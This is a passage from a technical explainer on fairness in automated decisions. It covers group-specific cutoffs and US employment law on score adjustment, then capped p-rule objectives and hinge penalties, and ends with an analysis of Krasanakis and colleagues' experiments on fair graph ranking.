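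The constraint changed decisions partly according to whether a student's other features resembled women's or men's. It turned 43 students from admission to rejection, including five women whose other features resembled men's. The p-rule was 0.714 without a constraint, and Zafar and colleagues' training method could raise it to at most 0.776. Group-specific cutoffs reached 0.783 at the same accuracy, and almost 1 with less than one percentage point of further accuracy loss. The gain at equal accuracy is tiny, but it matters more that the training method could not reach 0.8.

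Lipton and colleagues found those cutoffs by changing decisions one at a time. Each change moves the selection rate of that person's group by one divided by the group's size, and it reduces accuracy only slightly if the person's predicted probability is near one half. Their procedure calculates how much each change would close the gap per unit of accuracy lost, then makes the changes, starting with the largest ratio, until the p-rule reaches the target.

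They repeated the comparison on five public datasets, using the one-sided ratio.

| Prediction | Protected group | No constraint | Constraint in training | Group cutoffs at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns over $50,000 | Women | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Bank customer subscribes | Married people | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Defaults on a credit card | Women | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee leaves | Married people | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
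| Customer leaves | Married people | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The credit card row of the table overstates the advantage of group-specific cutoffs. On that data, the training constraint lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and also lowered the ratio, which Lipton and colleagues attribute to the method being an approximation. The cutoffs only had to match 74% accuracy, which left plenty of room to raise the ratio. Three of the five predictions are also not favourable outcomes, such as a bank flagging someone as a likely defaulter. In the income data, even group-specific cutoffs reached only 0.53 without further loss of accuracy, so a p-rule of 0.8 would have lowered accuracy more.

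Menon and Williamson ran a similar comparison on German Credit. They trained one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the protected characteristic, then combined the two with their formula. This made fewer errors than Zafar and colleagues' method at the stricter levels of fairness, measured by the difference in selection rates. They could also change λ without retraining either model.

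### The law on different cutoffs

Before 1991, some American employment tests in effect used group-specific cutoffs. The US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, reported scores on an aptitude test as percentiles within the applicant's own racial or ethnic group. A single percentile cutoff then selects the same share of every group. In the worked example, the 57th percentile is a score of 0.571 in group A and 0.429 in group B, which are the cutoffs for a p-rule of 1. A National Academies committee that studied the practice had reservations but recommended that some form of score adjustment continue.

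The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added a subsection to Title VII, found in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), that bars employers from taking a person's race, color, religion, sex or national origin into account when they adjust the scores of an employment test, set its cutoffs or change its results in any other way. It has no exception for employers trying to reduce a disparity. The subsection covers hiring, referral and promotion, so it does not apply to lending or university admissions, which are subject to other laws.

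Some personnel psychologists read the prohibition more narrowly. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a Portland State University course outline that summarises a 1994 article by Sackett and Wilk, describes it as aimed at adjustments made afterwards solely to remove adverse impact. On this reading, an employer could still consider group membership if doing so made the test more accurate without increasing its adverse impact. That would help an employer whose test underpredicts one group's performance, like the lender with the biased records. But the statute does not mention the employer's purpose, so relying on this reading would be a considerable risk.

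The prohibition protects people like the 27 members of group A in the worked example. In a hiring case, each of them would have lost the job because of their race or sex, despite scoring higher than all 45 people who gained a place. The small loss of utility does not justify this, since each applicant's legal right does not depend on how much the employer gains.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court extended the same concern beyond cutoffs. Eighteen firefighters sued New Haven after the city discarded their promotion test. Dorf (2009), in *The Supreme Court Decides the New Haven Firefighter Case*, describes the question as difficult, and the Court split five to four in the firefighters' favour. It held that an employer may discriminate intentionally to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A low ratio is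 not enough, because it bears only on the first step of a disparate-impact case. The Court added that this standard fits with the 1991 prohibition on adjusting scores by race.

An employer therefore cannot defend race-conscious decisions just by pointing out that its p-rule was 0.7. But the majority wrote that Title VII allows an employer to consider, before it gives a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Much of the later argument about algorithms is about whether choosing a model counts as designing a test or as changing its results.

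Federal agencies have since become more hostile to any use of race or sex. In an opinion of June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel attacked the EEOC's 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action as well as the testing guidelines. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) reports the office's view that the guidelines violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by encouraging race-conscious hiring preferences. On 29 June the EEOC voted to rescind the 1979 guidelines, arguing that they conflicted with Title VII, which gives every individual the same protection (EEOC, 2026).

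The guidelines required affirmative action plans to remedy discrimination or a manifest imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, to be temporary and flexible, and to avoid harming other workers unnecessarily (Paretti and Goldstein, 2026, *EEOC Rescinds Guidance on Permissible Affirmative Action*). An employer could defend itself in court by showing that it had relied on the guidelines in good faith, but this defence is no longer available for actions taken after the rescission (DirectEmployers, 2026). Two Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary plans, from 1979 and 1987, remain in force. The rescission made little difference to group-specific cutoffs on tests, which the statute already prohibited. It matters more for other measures, such as hiring targets, that employers had defended as affirmative action.

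Former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal of the Justice Department's opinion on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they objected that the opinion relied heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed, and ignored how the majority reconciled disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims. They also called disparate-impact law one of the few safeguards that lead employers to check automated decision systems for unjustified barriers. Their objections support a duty to look for disparities, but not the use of different cutoffs to remove them.

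Lipton and colleagues come closer to defending the cutoffs themselves. Leaving the law aside, they argue that cutoffs preserve the order of merit within each group, can avoid harming anyone in the protected group, and are easier for policymakers to reason about than the settings of a training constraint. Cutoffs also leave the model's probability estimates intact, whereas a training constraint distorts them until it is unclear what they estimate. They accept that treating groups differently may itself be discrimination in some settings, and give the example of Asian students in the United States, who are overrepresented in higher education and discriminated against there.

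The legal scholar Pauline Kim defends a different kind of group-aware design in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). Kim argues that building a model involves many choices, and that taking race into account in some of them, for instance to find and correct biased data, does not discriminate against anyone and so needs no special justification as affirmative action. The argument is stronger for an employer that notices its training data underrate women and collects better data than for one that adjusts a model until the p-rule reaches 0.8, whatever the reason for the gap.

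The mathematics makes it harder to distinguish acceptable training methods from unlawful cutoffs. Lipton and colleagues point out that if the other features reveal a person's group completely, a powerful enough model trained under the constraint can reproduce the group-specific cutoffs exactly, without receiving group membership as an input. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a training method did adopt group-specific cutoffs in this way. Lipton and colleagues conclude that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses group membership openly. A court could accept that reasoning and become more tolerant of open cutoffs where no statute prohibits them, but it could equally decide that the training method is also unlawful.

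## Capping the p-rule in the objective

Training constraints and group-specific cutoffs treat the threshold as a condition. The system has to meet it, and the developer keeps the most useful system that does. A developer can instead put the p-rule into the objective, the quantity that the training program tries to make as large as possible. The simplest version adds the p-rule to utility:

plain objective = utility + w·p-rule

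The penalty weight w works as an exchange rate. With w = 0.05, the program gives up as much as 0.005 of utility to raise the p-rule by 0.1. Nothing in this formula refers to 0.8, so the program may stop short of the threshold or go far past it. A *capped objective* ends the reward at τ:

capped objective = utility + w·min(p-rule, τ)

The capped and uncapped objectives are identical until the p-rule reaches τ. Above τ, raising the p-rule no longer increases the capped objective, so only utility counts. Krasanakis and colleagues use the capped form with a weight of 10 and a cap of 0.8 to rank the members of a network. Krasanakis, Papadopoulos and Kompatsiaris had already used the same cap with a weight of 1 in *Applying Fairness Constraints on Graph Node Ranks under Personalization Bias*.

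The usual reason to stop early is that closing the last part of a gap hurts performance the most, as it did for the lender with two equal groups. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations of systems that predict a quantity instead of a yes or no. In one simulation, removing almost half of the gap between two groups' predictions added only about a quarter as much error as removing all of it.

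### The cap as a penalty for falling short

For any number x, min(x, τ) = τ − max(0, τ − x). If τ is 0.8 and x is 0.7, both sides are 0.7, and if x is 0.9, both sides are 0.8. The capped objective is therefore

wτ + utility − w·max(0, τ − p-rule)

The term wτ is the same for every system, so it doesn't affect which system scores highest. Without it, the objective is utility minus a penalty proportional to the shortfall below τ. Optimisation researchers call this kind of penalty a *hinge* because its graph is flat above τ and slopes below it.

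A penalty can replace a constraint if it is *exact*, meaning that once its weight is large enough, the best solution of the penalised problem is also the best solution of the constrained one. The capped objective has this property. When the p-rule falls slightly below τ, the objective loses w for each unit of p-rule and gains some utility. If w is larger than the utility gained per unit, falling below τ lowers the objective. Rising above τ also lowers it, because the reward stays the same and utility drops. The best solution therefore has a p-rule of exactly τ. If w is smaller, the objective improves as the p-rule falls below τ, and the solution misses the threshold.

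The critical weight is therefore the utility lost per unit of p-rule at τ, which is the slope of the trade-off curve at that point. For the lender, the best utility at a p-rule of r is (0.5 + 0.25r)² / (2 + 1.5r²), and differentiating gives

loss per unit of p-rule = (0.5 + 0.25r)(1.5r − 1) / (2 + 1.5r²)²

This is zero at the lender's unconstrained p-rule of 0.667, about 0.016 at 0.8 and about 0.031 at 1. The 0.016 also follows from the multiplier λ of 0.034 that gave the group cutoffs. That multiplier applied to the gap between group B's selection rate and 0.8 times group A's. The gap equals the shortfall in the ratio times group A's rate of 0.473, so the value at 0.8 is 0.034 × 0.473, or 0.016.

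| Weight w | Plain objective: p-rule (utility lost) | Capped objective at 0.8: p-rule (utility lost) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 (3.6%) | 0.80 (0.7%) |
| 0.02 | 0.84 (1.1%) | 0.80 (0.7%) |
| 0.01 | 0.745 (0.2%) | 0.745 (0.2%) |

With w = 0.01 the cap has no effect, because the p-rule stays below 0.8. Writing 0.8 into the objective therefore doesn't guarantee a p-rule of 0.8. Above the critical weight of 0.016, though, the cap makes the result much less sensitive to w. Under the plain objective, roughly doubling the weight from 0.016 to 0.031 raises the lender's p-rule from 0.8 to 1. Under the capped objective, every weight above 0.016 gives 0.8, so the developer only needs to choose a weight that is high enough.

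The critical weight depends on the units of utility. If the lender counted its gains in thousandths, the critical weight would be 16 instead of 0.016, so a weight of 10 is neither large nor small by itself.

A penalty can also have no effect below a certain weight. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) derives this minimum weight for an institution that pays a penalty on the difference between two groups' selection rates. If the penalty is proportional to the difference, the weight needed to change the institution's behaviour does not depend on the size of the difference. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the difference, the weight needed falls as the difference grows. The lender has no such minimum, because some of its applicants are right at the break-even point and the first changes cost it almost nothing.

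### When a small improvement is not worth making

The slope at τ is enough to tell whether a given weight will bring the p-rule up to the cap only if each increase in the p-rule reduces utility by at least as much as the one before. In the variant where group B's chances of repaying run from 0 to 0.4, every approval in that group loses money, and the later increases reduce utility by less than some of the earlier ones. At a p-rule of 0.8, the loss of utility per unit of p-rule is 0.069. Yet with a weight of 0.072, the capped objective is highest at a p-rule of about 0.36, because going from there to 0.8 would lose 0.0325 of utility and add only 0.0320 through the weighted p-rule.

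With the same weight, the uncapped objective raises the p-rule to 1, because doing so loses 0.0456 and gains 0.0464. Here the cap makes the system much less fair than the uncapped reward would, because it removes the part of the reward that made a large change worthwhile.

For the best p-rule to reach τ, w must exceed the average increase in loss per unit of p-rule from any lower p-rule up to τ. In this variant, that happens at a weight of about 0.073, where the best p-rule jumps from about 0.4 to 0.8. The plain objective cannot produce 0.8 at any weight because its best p-rule jumps from about 0.3 to 1.

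*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that a weighted sum of hinge penalties is exact when each weight is above its constraint's multiplier. The proof assumes, in effect, that a straight line through the best solution at τ lies on or above the whole trade-off curve. No such line exists in the variant, but a capped objective with a weight above 0.073 still gives the right answer, so the assumption is sufficient but not necessary for exactness.

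The jump comes from the ratio, and penalising the shortfall in the linear form of the condition removes it:

utility − w·max(0, τ·q_unprotected − q_protected)

In the variant, a weight of 0.15 gives a p-rule of about 0.33, a weight of 0.20 gives about 0.74, and any weight of 0.207 or more gives 0.8. The selection rates now enter linearly and utility is concave in them, so the problem is convex. *Stochastic Compositional Optimization via Hybrid Momentum Frank–Wolfe* (2026) states the general result: in a convex problem with a well-behaved dual, every weight above the largest multiplier makes the penalty exact. But the linear shortfall shrinks with the selection rates, so a rare outcome needs a larger weight. The calculation also assumes that the program can set the two selection rates freely. If it adjusts a model's parameters instead, the problem is still non-convex.

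### Why the shape of the penalty matters

Squaring the shortfall, as many developers would do to get a smooth curve, makes small shortfalls count for very little, since 0.01 becomes 0.0001. In the original lending example, a squared penalty with w = 0.05 leaves the p-rule at 0.72. Reaching 0.799 takes a weight of about 8, some 500 times the hinge's critical weight, and no finite weight reaches 0.8. *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification* (2025) avoids the quadratic penalty because a solution is guaranteed to meet the constraints only as the weight goes to infinity. *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints* (2025) draws the same contrast between the hinge and various smooth penalties.

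Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*, found the same difference when they trained a small neural network on the Adult census data to score high earners above low earners. The constraints required men's and women's true positive rates to be within half a percentage point of each other at several cutoffs, and likewise their false positive rates. The hinge penalty satisfied every constraint with a weight of 20, while the squared hinge needed a weight of 800. When both met the constraints about equally well, the hinge also gave the better AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner.

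Their theorem requires that wherever a constraint is violated, some small change to the model reduces the violation at or above a minimum rate. The weight then has to exceed the steepest slope of the utility divided by that rate, which is the worst-case version of the critical weight. On Adult, the number they computed to check the condition was about 0.0001 by the end of training, so the guaranteed weight would probably be far above the 20 that was enough. The theorem is therefore more useful as reassurance that some finite weight works than as a way to find it.

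Actual selection rates don't meet the condition because they change in jumps. Yang and colleagues trained on smooth substitutes, so the guarantee covers the substitutes rather than the actual decisions. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) applies a penalty method to a constraint that, much like the p-rule, keeps two groups' rates within a set factor of each other. In one version, each person counts as max(0, 0.5 + score) instead of as selected or rejected, so someone with a score of 5 counts as 5.5 selections. A penalty can be exact for a ratio of these substitute rates while the p-rule for the actual decisions is well below τ.

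### Finding the weight

Developers rarely know the trade-off curve in advance, so they have to search for a suitable weight. *Exact Reformulation* solves the problem repeatedly with increasing weights. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) compares two simpler methods on synthetic data: fixing the weight at 5,000 and choosing it by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out parts of the data. In the same paper's image tests, a penalty on the whole gap, without a cap, scored 0.551 on the FairFace dataset with all five networks. A method that builds the constraint into the network scored between 0.670 and 0.777. The five identical scores suggest that the penalty had outweighed accuracy and the networks were giving everyone the same answer.

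A program can also learn the weight as a Lagrange multiplier. Padala and Gujar (2018) use this method in *FNNC* to add a disparate-impact constraint to a neural network's loss. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) compares a model with learned multipliers to one with every multiplier fixed at 1.

If the final p-rule under a capped objective is at the cap, the weight was large enough. If it is lower, either the weight was too small or the model cannot reach the cap. When the model cannot reach it, a hard constraint at that level has no solution, but the capped objective still returns the best compromise. On the altered admissions data from Lipton and colleagues, where one training method could not get past a p-rule of 0.776, the capped objective would have returned a usable model, though not one that meets the four-fifths rule.

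### What the cap stops rewarding

Suppose the lender already has a good approval rule with a p-rule of 0.95, which approves 440 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 418 of 1,000 from group B. If the lender retrains with the capped objective, it will approve 473 and 378 instead. Utility rises by 2.1% and the p-rule falls to 0.8, but the fairness term in the objective doesn't change. Under the plain objective with w = 0.05, the fall in the p-rule would have lowered the objective by 0.0075, more than twice the 0.0034 gain in utility.

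This can happen without anyone deciding to make a system less fair. A lender might add a feature that predicts repayment a little better and also correlates with group membership. The old model had a p-rule of 0.95 only because utility happened to be highest there, and the cap does nothing to keep the p-rule at that level.

The capped objective also gives the same score to two systems with equal utility and p-rules of 0.80 and 0.95. Which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the starting point of training. This is a legal weakness for an employer, because a worker who sues could point to the 0.95 system as an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

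### Training near the kink

The slope of the capped objective changes abruptly at τ. For the lender with w = 0.05, the objective rises by 0.034 per unit of p-rule just below 0.8 and falls by 0.016 per unit just above it. Gradient methods take smaller steps as the slope flattens near the best solution, but this slope doesn't flatten. With a fixed step size, the p-rule keeps rising above 0.8 and falling back below it. The upward steps are about twice as long as the downward ones, so the system spends about a third of its time below the threshold and may be there when training ends.

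A much larger weight makes the swings worse. With w = 10, each step from below is about 600 times as long as each step from above, so a step from below can push the p-rule far past 0.8, and the program can then take a long time to bring it back. In theory, any weight above the critical one gives the same best solution, but that doesn't guarantee that training will find it equally easily.

Most neural networks train on batches of a few dozen or a few hundred people, and a batch's p-rule is a poor, noisy estimate of the system's, so the penalty sometimes switches on for systems that comfortably meet the threshold. Yang and colleagues keep a running estimate of each constraint across batches, because training on single-batch estimates isn't guaranteed to converge. They acknowledge that the estimate may fluctuate around the boundary, but argue that small enough steps control this. They saw no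 instability in their experiments.

Two other approaches avoid the kink. Krasanakis and colleagues search without gradients, trying several values for each of a few parameters and keeping the best. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) replaces the weighted reward with a hard constraint on disparate impact, again using smooth substitutes for the decisions.

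### Margins, a second slope and a rounded corner

Because of sampling error, a developer who has to pass an audit should set the cap above the required ratio. With 1,000 people per group, for example, a system needs a p-rule of 0.89 in training to pass reliably. If the lender sets its cap there, its loss of utility rises from 0.7% to about 1.8%, and the critical weight rises from 0.016 to 0.024. If it moves the cap to 0.89 but leaves the weight at 0.02, it gets a p-rule of 0.84, because beyond that point the utility lost by improving the p-rule exceeds the reward.

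A margin can also adjust to the amount of data if the developer caps the lower confidence limit of the p-rule instead of the p-rule itself. With a one-sided 95% limit and a positive rate of 50% in the unprotected group, the observed ratio has to reach about 0.87 with 1,000 people per group, and 0.82 with 10,000, for the limit to reach 0.8. With 100 per group, even a ratio of 1 has a lower limit of 0.79, so the program could not remove the penalty.

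*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a stricter procedure based on confidence bounds. The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find the model with the lowest error among those it predicts will pass a fairness test, then runs the test on the other part. If the bound on the model's measured discrimination is too high, it returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) adds a correction that widens the interval during the search, because an algorithm that tries many models on the same data tends to overestimate the chance that the model it selects will pass. The same correction would suit a capped objective, which selects a model in the same way.

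Margins do not restore any pull above the cap. For that, the developer can keep a smaller weight v on improvements beyond τ:

utility + w·min(p-rule, τ) + v·max(0, p-rule − τ)

This equals a plain objective with weight v plus a capped one with weight w − v. For the lender, with w = 0.05, the objective is highest at a p-rule of 0.8 for any v below 0.016, and at 0.84 for v = 0.02. Even a small v breaks ties. With v = 0.002, a system with a p-rule of 0.95 scores higher than one at 0.80 unless its utility is lower by more than 0.0003, about 0.2% of the lender's total. A developer seems to have little reason to leave this term out, unless the aim is to do no more than the threshold requires.

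The developer can smooth the kink by replacing max(0, x) with s·ln(1 + e^(x/s)), where a smaller s gives a sharper bend. At τ, the smoothed penalty has half the slope that the original has just below τ, so the weight needed to reach τ doubles, to 0.032 for the lender. With s = 0.01, a weight of 0.05 raises the p-rule slightly past the cap, to 0.807, while a weight of 0.02, which was enough with the original penalty, leaves it at 0.789.

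### Other objectives that stop at a target

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Utility and Fairness in Submodular Maximization*, cap fairness in problems where a program picks a fixed number of items to serve many people, such as sites for clinics. They measure fairness by the average benefit to the worst-off group and require it to reach a share τ of the highest value that any selection could achieve. Their capped term is the average over groups of

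min(1, group's average benefit / (τ × best achievable minimum))

The average of the groups' capped benefits reaches 1 when every group has enough. The simpler algorithm adds items until this happens, then uses the remaining picks to increase total benefit, so it needs no weight w. The other algorithm also caps total benefit, at a share α of its maximum, and searches for the largest α at which a selection can meet both targets. Both algorithms cap each group's benefit separately because an average of capped benefits keeps the property of diminishing returns that makes step-by-step selection work well, which the minimum over groups lacks.

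This cap permits large gaps between groups. In a small example, two items must cover as many as possible of twelve people, nine in one group and three in the other. With τ above zero and at most 0.6, the best choice covers seven of the nine and one of the three. That meets the target, but the ratio of the coverage rates is 0.43. With a higher τ, the best choice covers five of the nine and two of the three, a ratio of 0.83. The target protects the worst-off group's level of benefit, so the better-off group can receive far more without penalty. The p-rule has the opposite weakness, because a system can raise it by giving the better-off group less.

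*Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset* (2025) applies a penalty instead of adding a reward. It selects rules that recommend an intervention to part of a population, and it sets a minimum benefit τ for the protected group. If a rule gives that group less than τ, the algorithm divides the rule's overall benefit by 1 + τ − (the protected group's benefit). Otherwise, the overall benefit counts in full. The penalty shrinks smoothly to zero as the group's benefit rises to τ, and there is no weight to choose.

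However, the choice of units has the same effect as a weight. Suppose the required benefit is $10,000 a year and a rule gives the protected group $9,000. Counted in thousands of dollars, the shortfall is 1 and the algorithm halves the rule's score, but counted in dollars, the shortfall is 1,000 and the algorithm divides the score by 1,001. A capped p-rule has less of this problem, because the ratio has no units and only the utility needs a scale.

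## Experiments that compare capped and uncapped objectives

In theory, a cap with a high enough weight holds the p-rule at the threshold and preserves utility. Krasanakis and colleagues tested this in 2020 on three social networks, and again in a larger study in 2021.

### How the algorithms score people

Both studies concern algorithms that score the members of a network. Suppose a company knows that 50 users of its social network like cooking and wants to recommend a cooking group to others. The algorithm gives those 50 people a starting value of 1 and everyone else 0, then passes the values along friendship links, so people with many short chains of links to the 50 end up with high scores. In one common version, *personalised PageRank*, 85% of a person's score comes from their friends' scores and 15% from their own starting value. *Heat kernels* work similarly but weight long and short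 chains differently.

The scores can be unfair if the starting people come mostly from one group. If 45 of the 50 are men, and men in the network are mostly friends with men, women who like cooking tend to get low scores.

The algorithm produces scores, not yes-or-no decisions, so Krasanakis and colleagues adapted the p-rule. They divide each person's score by the highest score in the network and treat the result as that person's chance of a recommendation. A group's expected selection rate is then its average scaled score, which gives

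p-rule for scores = lower group's mean score / higher group's mean score

If women's average score is 0.03 and men's is 0.04, the p-rule computed from those averages is 0.75. This ratio changes smoothly, so it avoids the jumps that make ordinary selection rates hard to train on. But a real system may recommend only the 100 highest scorers, and the p-rule of those recommendations can be very different.

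The simplest way to raise this p-rule is to multiply every score in the lower group by a constant, here 1.33 for the women. Krasanakis and colleagues expected better results from changing the starting values and running the algorithm again, because the new scores would still follow the network's links. Their method compares each person's scaled score with their starting value. If d is the difference, the new starting value is

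a·e^(−b·d) + (1 − a)·e^(b·d)

Each group has its own a and b. With a = 0 and b = 10, someone who started at 0 receives a new starting value of about 2.7 if they got a scaled score of 0.1, and 1 if they got no score. A program searches for the four numbers that give the best value of the objective.

### The 2020 study: the same weight with and without a cap

Utility in the 2020 objective is closeness to the original ranking, measured by the average change in scaled scores. The uncapped version adds the p-rule with a weight of 1, and the capped version differs only in replacing the p-rule with min(p-rule, 0.8).

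Two of the networks each consist of one Facebook user's friends and the links among them, with 347 and 170 people. In both, gender is the protected characteristic, and the algorithm predicts an anonymised education attribute. The third network links 18,470 Twitter accounts that retweeted each other's political posts. Its only recorded attribute is whether an account is on the left or the right, so the researchers made one side the protected group and had the algorithm predict membership of the other.

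The experiments used 10%, 20% or 30% of each network as training data, with five random samples of each size, and averaged the results on the remaining people. The reported p-rule is the lower of the values for the whole network and for the held-out people. A second, biased set of runs excluded protected people from those with starting values. Each cell below gives the AUC (how reliably people with the predicted attribute outscore people without it), followed by the p-rule.

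| Network and algorithm | Unedited | Uncapped | Capped at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased start** | | | |
| Facebook (347), PageRank | 0.54, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.94 | 0.53, 0.92 |
| Facebook (170), PageRank | 0.55, 0.92 | 0.53, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.91 |
| Facebook (347), heat kernel | 0.53, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.95 | 0.52, 0.89 |
| Facebook (170), heat kernel | 0.56, 0.83 | 0.51, 0.96 | 0.51, 0.92 |
| **Biased start** | | | |
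| Facebook (347), PageRank | 0.53, 0.69 | 0.53, 0.95 | 0.52, 0.90 |
| Facebook (170), PageRank | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.52, 0.93 | 0.52, 0.82 |
| Twitter, PageRank | 0.58, 0 | 0.49, 0.93 | 0.53, 0.80 |
| Facebook (347), heat kernel | 0.54, 0.37 | 0.47, 0.81 | 0.49, 0.82 |
| Facebook (170), heat kernel | 0.55, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.81 |
| Twitter, heat kernel | 0.58, 0 | 0.44, 0.96 | 0.45, 0.80 |

With a biased start, the capped runs had a lower average p-rule (0.83) than the uncapped runs (0.91), as expected, and every capped average was at least 0.80. Two of the capped averages were exactly 0.80, so some of the 15 samples behind each one fell below 0.80 unless the samples gave almost identical results.

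The capped runs were only slightly more accurate, with an average AUC of 0.505 compared with 0.495 for the uncapped ones. Both figures are close to 0.5, the score for random guessing, and even the unedited algorithm never scored above 0.58. The cap is supposed to preserve the quality of a ranking, but these rankings had almost no quality to preserve.

With an unbiased start, the unedited rankings already had p-rules above 0.8. Above that value, the capped objective depends only on closeness to the original ranking, so the optimum is to leave the ranking unchanged. The capped method still changed the rankings, and in one case lowered the AUC from 0.56 to 0.51. The likely reason is that the editing formula cannot exactly reproduce the original starting values. In 2021, Krasanakis and colleagues added a term that lets it do so.

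The search was also imprecise. On the larger Facebook network with a heat kernel and a biased start, the capped run had a higher p-rule than the uncapped one, 0.82 against 0.81. The uncapped objective always rewards an increase in the p-rule at least as much as the capped one does, so an exact search could not produce this result, except in a tie, if it measured the p-rule on the same people as the table does. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table therefore mean little.

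### The 2021 study: more networks, and a different weight

The 2021 study used 12 networks, including Amazon products that people buy together, scientific papers that cite each other, and software components that call each other. The researchers ran PageRank and heat kernels with two settings each, and also ran all four with an extra *sweep* step, which divides each node's score by the score it would get if every node started with the same value. This reduces the advantage of well-connected nodes.

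They tested the 2020 method, now named FairPers, and a new one named FairEdit. FairEdit can keep part of the original starting values, and its measure of closeness to the original ranking is less affected by a few very high scores. Each figure below is an average from 48 runs, with four algorithms run on each of the 12 networks.

| Method | AUC | p-rule | Runs with p-rule ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
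| **Without sweep** | | | |
| Unedited | 0.76 | 0.52 | 21% |
| FairPers, uncapped | 0.66 | 0.93 | 92% |
| FairPers, capped | 0.72 | 0.86 | 79% |
| FairEdit, uncapped | 0.69 | 0.92 | 88% |
| FairEdit, capped | 0.72 | 0.86 | 90% |
| **With sweep** | | | |
| Unedited | 0.77 | 0.51 | 23% |
| FairPers, uncapped | 0.66 | 0.95 | 96% |
| FairPers, capped | 0.72 | 0.88 | 92% |
| FairEdit, uncapped | 0.70 | 0.94 | 92% |
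| FairEdit, capped | 0.76 | 0.88 | 94% |

The cap looks much better in these results. Capped FairPers recovers 0.06 of the 0.10 in AUC that the uncapped version loses, but its p-rule is 0.07 lower. Without the sweep step, it also meets the threshold less often, in 38 of 48 runs compared with 44 for the uncapped version.

To test these differences, the researchers ranked eight methods on every run, from 1 for the best to 8 for the worst, and averaged the ranks. They counted a difference of more than 1.6 in average rank as significant. Without the sweep step, the cap worsened FairPers's p-rule rank from 2.2 to 4.3 and FairEdit's from 2.2 to 4.2, and both changes are significant. FairPers's AUC rank improved from 5.8 to 4.6 and FairEdit's from 4.6 to 4.1, but neither change is significant. The same is true with the sweep step.

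Even the significant results are less certain than they appear. The critical difference of 1.6 is close to what the standard formula gives for 48 independent runs, but the four runs on each network are not independent. With only 12 independent observations, the critical difference would be about 3, and no difference between a capped and an uncapped version would be significant. The right value is probably between 1.6 and 3.

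The comparison also changes the fairness weight along with the cap, from 1 in the uncapped versions to 10 in the capped ones. On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, with one PageRank setting and no sweep, uncapped FairEdit had a p-rule of 0.43 and an AUC of 0.87, while capped FairEdit had 0.82 for both. The cap cannot explain the higher p-rule, because the uncapped run never reached 0.8, so a capped objective with the same weight would have had the same best solution. The tenfold weight made the ranking fairer and less accurate.

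In most runs the uncapped version's p-rule went well past 0.8, and in those runs the cap probably explains most of the drop in the p-rule. It is harder to tell how much of the AUC gain comes from the cap. Capped runs with a weight of 1, or uncapped runs with a weight of 10, would have separated the effect of the cap from that of the weight. The 2020 study held the weight constant, but on networks where the algorithms could barely predict anything.

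Fairness may also reduce accuracy more on these datasets than it would elsewhere. Most of the networks have no obvious protected characteristic, so the researchers usually picked one community for the algorithm to predict and another to protect. In 8 of the 12 networks, these communities do not overlap or one group has all the positive labels, so a perfectly accurate ranking would be very unfair by the p-rule. An employer or lender normally has some qualified applicants in every group, and can raise the ratio partly by finding more of them.

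### Why the results miss the cap

The capped runs have an average p-rule of 0.86 to 0.88, not 0.80, partly because a cap removes the reward for going higher but does not lower the p-rule of a ranking that already passes. In about a fifth of the runs, the unedited ranking already passed.

The search method probably adds to this. It tries five evenly spaced values for one number at a time, then halves the range, and stops when the choice of value changes the objective by less than 0.01. With a weight of 10, a shortfall of 0.01 in the p-rule lowers the objective by 0.1. Overshooting by the same amount usually lowers the objective much less, so a coarse search tends to settle above the cap.

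The researchers also measured the p-rule on held-out nodes, where it can differ greatly from that of the whole network. Simple rescaling, which multiplies each group's scores by a constant, makes the p-rule of the whole network exactly 1. On the held-out nodes, the p-rule averaged only 0.68 and passed 0.8 in about a third of the runs. A likely cause is that the nodes with starting values hold much of the total score, so balancing the whole network can leave the other nodes unbalanced.

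The capped methods repeatedly missed the threshold on DBLP, a network of almost a million researchers linked by joint papers. Without the sweep step, capped FairEdit had p-rules between 0.66 and 0.75 there, no better overall than the unedited rankings. These p-rules account for four of its five failures. Krasanakis and colleagues connect the problem with PageRank and suggest that the editing formula needs more terms for this network. But the heat kernels also missed the threshold without the sweep step, which raised the p-rule to 0.96 or more.

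A higher weight would probably not have helped, because the uncapped runs used a tenth of the weight and had almost the same p-rules. The protected group has only 193 members, so its average score among the held-out nodes depends on few people. Even rescaling reached p-rules of only 0.73 to 0.95 on the same runs.

### A ranking that separates the groups and still passes

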